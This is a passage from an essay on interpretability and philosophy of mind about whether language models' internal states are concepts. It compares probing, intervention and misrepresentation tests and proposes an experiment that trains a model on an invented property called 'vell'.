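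Having a concept requires more than availability, even if the parallel is exact. Someone looking at two similar red chips can use the difference between them to guide what she says and chooses, but Kelly's re-identification condition also requires a capacity that she can use after the chips are gone. The prompts about unnamed animals come closer to meeting this condition than the prompts about France.

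Knowledge can also influence a state without making it conceptual. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey make it slightly blue, apparently because they expect bananas to be yellow. The philosopher Fiona Macpherson argues that someone without the relevant colour concepts could still have the same kind of experience. So a model's "yellow" direction isn't conceptual just because it is more active for a grey banana than for a grey box. Whether the state affects the model's conclusions matters more.

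It is also unclear which thinker the constraint should apply to. Lampinen and colleagues' factual direction reversed during some conversations, and it may have been tracking the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Gurnee and colleagues report that, after post-training, the J-space also contains the assistant's reactions while the model is still processing the user's message. A test of the model playing one character may therefore not show what it can do when playing another.

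### Getting it wrong

Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes cause it too. As with the white ball under a red lamp, the causes alone don't make either response a mistake. Millière and Buckner explain that theories of representation typically appeal to the state's function. On these theories, the state represents flies, and misrepresents bees as flies, if selection favoured it because it helped frogs catch flies. In a network, training could play the part of selection.

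In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for testing whether an activation in a language model represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activation must be capable of misrepresenting the property. A probe tests the first criterion and an intervention tests the second. Millière and Buckner describe a test for the third that starts from the model's mistakes.

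Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A researcher can check whether the probe for the subject's number reads *plural*. If it does, she shifts the activation towards *singular* without changing the other information. If the model then writes "is", she has some evidence that it made the mistake because it represented the subject as plural.

The test needs a control, because a strong enough shift towards *singular* might produce "is" regardless of what caused the mistake. She could add the same vector in cases where the model wrote "are" even though the probe's output was already *singular*. If this corrected those mistakes as often as the original ones, the original corrections would not be evidence of misrepresentation.

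The fly-or-bee problem can also return. Perhaps the direction encodes the number of the nearest noun, not the subject. Then it correctly encoded "cabinets" as plural, and the model's error was using it to choose the verb. Shifting the activation would correct the output either way. The researcher could distinguish the two possibilities with "The keys to the cabinet", which the model correctly continues with "are". A direction for the subject's number should read *plural* here, and one for the nearest noun's number should read *singular*. She would still need a theory of function to call either reading correct, but she would know which property the theory has to explain.

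Passing the test would support the claim that a state represents something, which goes further than showing that it carries information. It would not favour a conceptual representation over a nonconceptual one, because nonconceptual states, such as the frog's and those in early vision, can also misrepresent.

### What the positions disagree about

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections, and that concepts connect the many forms in which one thing appears. They cite a feature for transit infrastructure that is active for trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Another feature, for eyes, is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in a typed smiley and computer code that draws eyes. If the main function of a concept is to recognise the same thing in different forms, transfer across formats is strong evidence for a concept,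 and these features perform that function impressively well.

They treat connections between features, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball, as a further level of understanding. Evans, by contrast, held that nobody could have the concept of a basketball player without being able to think of particular people as basketball players. Animals can also recognise the same thing in different forms. Someone who calls that ability conceptual will find concepts in networks fairly easily, and will have little reason to ask whether networks have nonconceptual content.

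Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning depends largely on its role among other concepts, which are the relations that Beckmann and Queloz place at the higher level. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists, so its meaning cannot come from contact with one. A model could learn the roles of concepts from human writing, which is full of evidence about how they relate. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that to decide whether a model has meanings, we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because its architecture and training objective cannot settle the question. They need evidence such as the finding that when *Spanish* is changed to *French*, the author and the currency change to match.

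Millière and Buckner list several objections. If meaning depends on the whole network of relations, any change of belief threatens to change every meaning. It is also hard to derive a thought's truth conditions from relations among states. The most pressing objection for the experiments is that a model may have learned which words occur together without making the inferences that give a concept its role. A person can treat an apple's red colour as a reason to think it is ripe, but a model might produce "ripe" after "red" only because writers often do.

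Sceptics build on this objection. Millière and Buckner cite Titus, who argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains language models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. Sceptics have a good reply to many results in this field. People write about red things in similar ways in English and French, and draw the same conclusions about them. A state that tracked only patterns in text could therefore transfer between languages, add neatly to other states and support familiar conclusions.

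The reply is less convincing when the right output departs from ordinary text, as under a newly invented rule. A sceptic could say that the model has learned a more abstract pattern. But if the sceptic always predicts the same behaviour as everyone else, they disagree only about reference, meaning whether the model's states are about colours or only about words. Bender and Koller hold that training on text leaves out the necessary connection to the world. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen reply that models may inherit reference from the people who wrote the text, much as we can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it.

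Settling that dispute would not settle whether models have concepts, because a state can refer to something without being a concept, as a frog's state can refer to flies. The same survey reports Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should study a model's representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Her advice also applies to the narrower question of conceptual content, if the studies compare hypotheses that make different predictions.

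### What each kind of test can separate

A fair comparison needs a strong nonconceptual alternative, such as the hypothesis that a state carries information about red, guides some of the model's processing and can misrepresent color, but serves a limited set of tasks and does not support inference in general.

| Test | What a conceptual reading predicts | What the nonconceptual rival predicts | Does the result separate them? |
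|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A probe for red works with new objects and in new formats | The same, if the state tracks red reliably | No |
| Geometry | The vector for red stays fixed or changes by a rule | The same, since maps and sensors can also have regular structure | No |
| Intervention | Changing the state changes whatever depends on the colour, in any task | Changing the state affects only the tasks it serves | Yes, if researchers test several unrelated uses |
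| New combinations | The model handles all sensible combinations, apart from slips | It succeeds within one domain, or fails where the format makes two things hard to tell apart | Partly, because patterned failures tell us more than successes |
| Binding | Exchanging what belongs to what changes the conclusions as well as the answers the model looks up | The exchange changes only what the model looks up | Only if the test requires inference |

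Most of the available evidence is in the first two rows, or comes from interventions that test one kind of output. The swaps in the J-space are an exception. Opiełka and colleagues' results are another, since the heads that encoded a relation most stably were mostly not the ones that drove the answers. This is a problem for interpreting those states as conceptual, although another state could still both encode the relation stably and drive the answers.

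### A combined experiment

A better experiment would teach a model a new property, here called "vell", then test whether one state for that property serves unrelated purposes. Researchers would further train an open language model on text from an invented world. The text states that everything from the grey valley or made by a smith called Orla is vell, and that vell things dissolve in water. It also contains thousands of entries from a warehouse catalogue of stones, which lists vell stones in the left column and other stones in the right. Nobody in the training text packs a vell thing or lies about one.

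The test prompts would introduce coins, fruit and cloth without using the word "vell". Given a coin that Orla made, the model would have four tasks: choose its column in the catalogue, predict what a night of rain would do to it, advise a courier on packing it, and invent a lie that would lead a thief to ruin it. The model should tell the courier to keep the coin dry but persuade the thief to wash it. A state that only made words like "dry" more likely would improve the packing advice but make the lie less effective.

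In a second copy of the model, the training text would state that vell things crumble unless they stay wet. The right advice to the courier and the right lie would then swap. Ordinary associations with coins and water would be the same in both copies, so they could not explain success in both.

The researchers would find the vell direction using only stones from the grey valley in the catalogue task. They would then replace its value in prompts about Orla's coins in all four tasks, where a direction for the valley would not work. On the conceptual reading, the replacement should change the answer in each task in a different way and leave answers about the coin's weight unchanged. On the nonconceptual reading, the state could recombine perfectly within the catalogue task, putting coins, fruit and cloth in the right column every time, yet have no effect in the tasks about the rain, the packing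 and the lie.

If the catalogue direction failed in the packing task, the researchers would need to run Tan and colleagues' check by extracting a second direction from the packing task. If that direction worked, it would suggest that the model encodes the property twice.

The researchers should also check, without intervening, whether the model succeeds at the four tasks for the same objects. Suppose it gets each task right for 80 per cent of objects. If the tasks used four independent routes, it would get all four right for about 41 per cent of objects (0.8⁴). If its mistakes came from one shared state, it would get all four right for close to 80 per cent. Unfamiliar objects might make every task harder, so they would need to compare these results with the model's answers about the same objects' other properties.

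In some prompts, a later line would reveal that Orla had not made the coin. A model with the concept should then revise the state and all four answers together. The researchers could also apply the misrepresentation test to the model's own mistakes, because they would know exactly which things the training text had made vell. Most studies of natural words lack such a standard of correctness.

Passing every test would rule out the cases of the apple-sorting machine, the map and the insulated state. It would not persuade someone who thinks concepts require conscious experience. And if Heck is right to distinguish states from contents, it would be evidence first about the model's abilities, and only then about the kind of content its states have.

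The experiment with Spanish passages makes it seem more likely that the model uses one state to fill in the catalogue and another to answer questions, give advice and invent lies. The second state would be a good candidate for a concept, while the first would be a nonconceptual encoding of the same property, even though a probe could read "vell" equally well from both.
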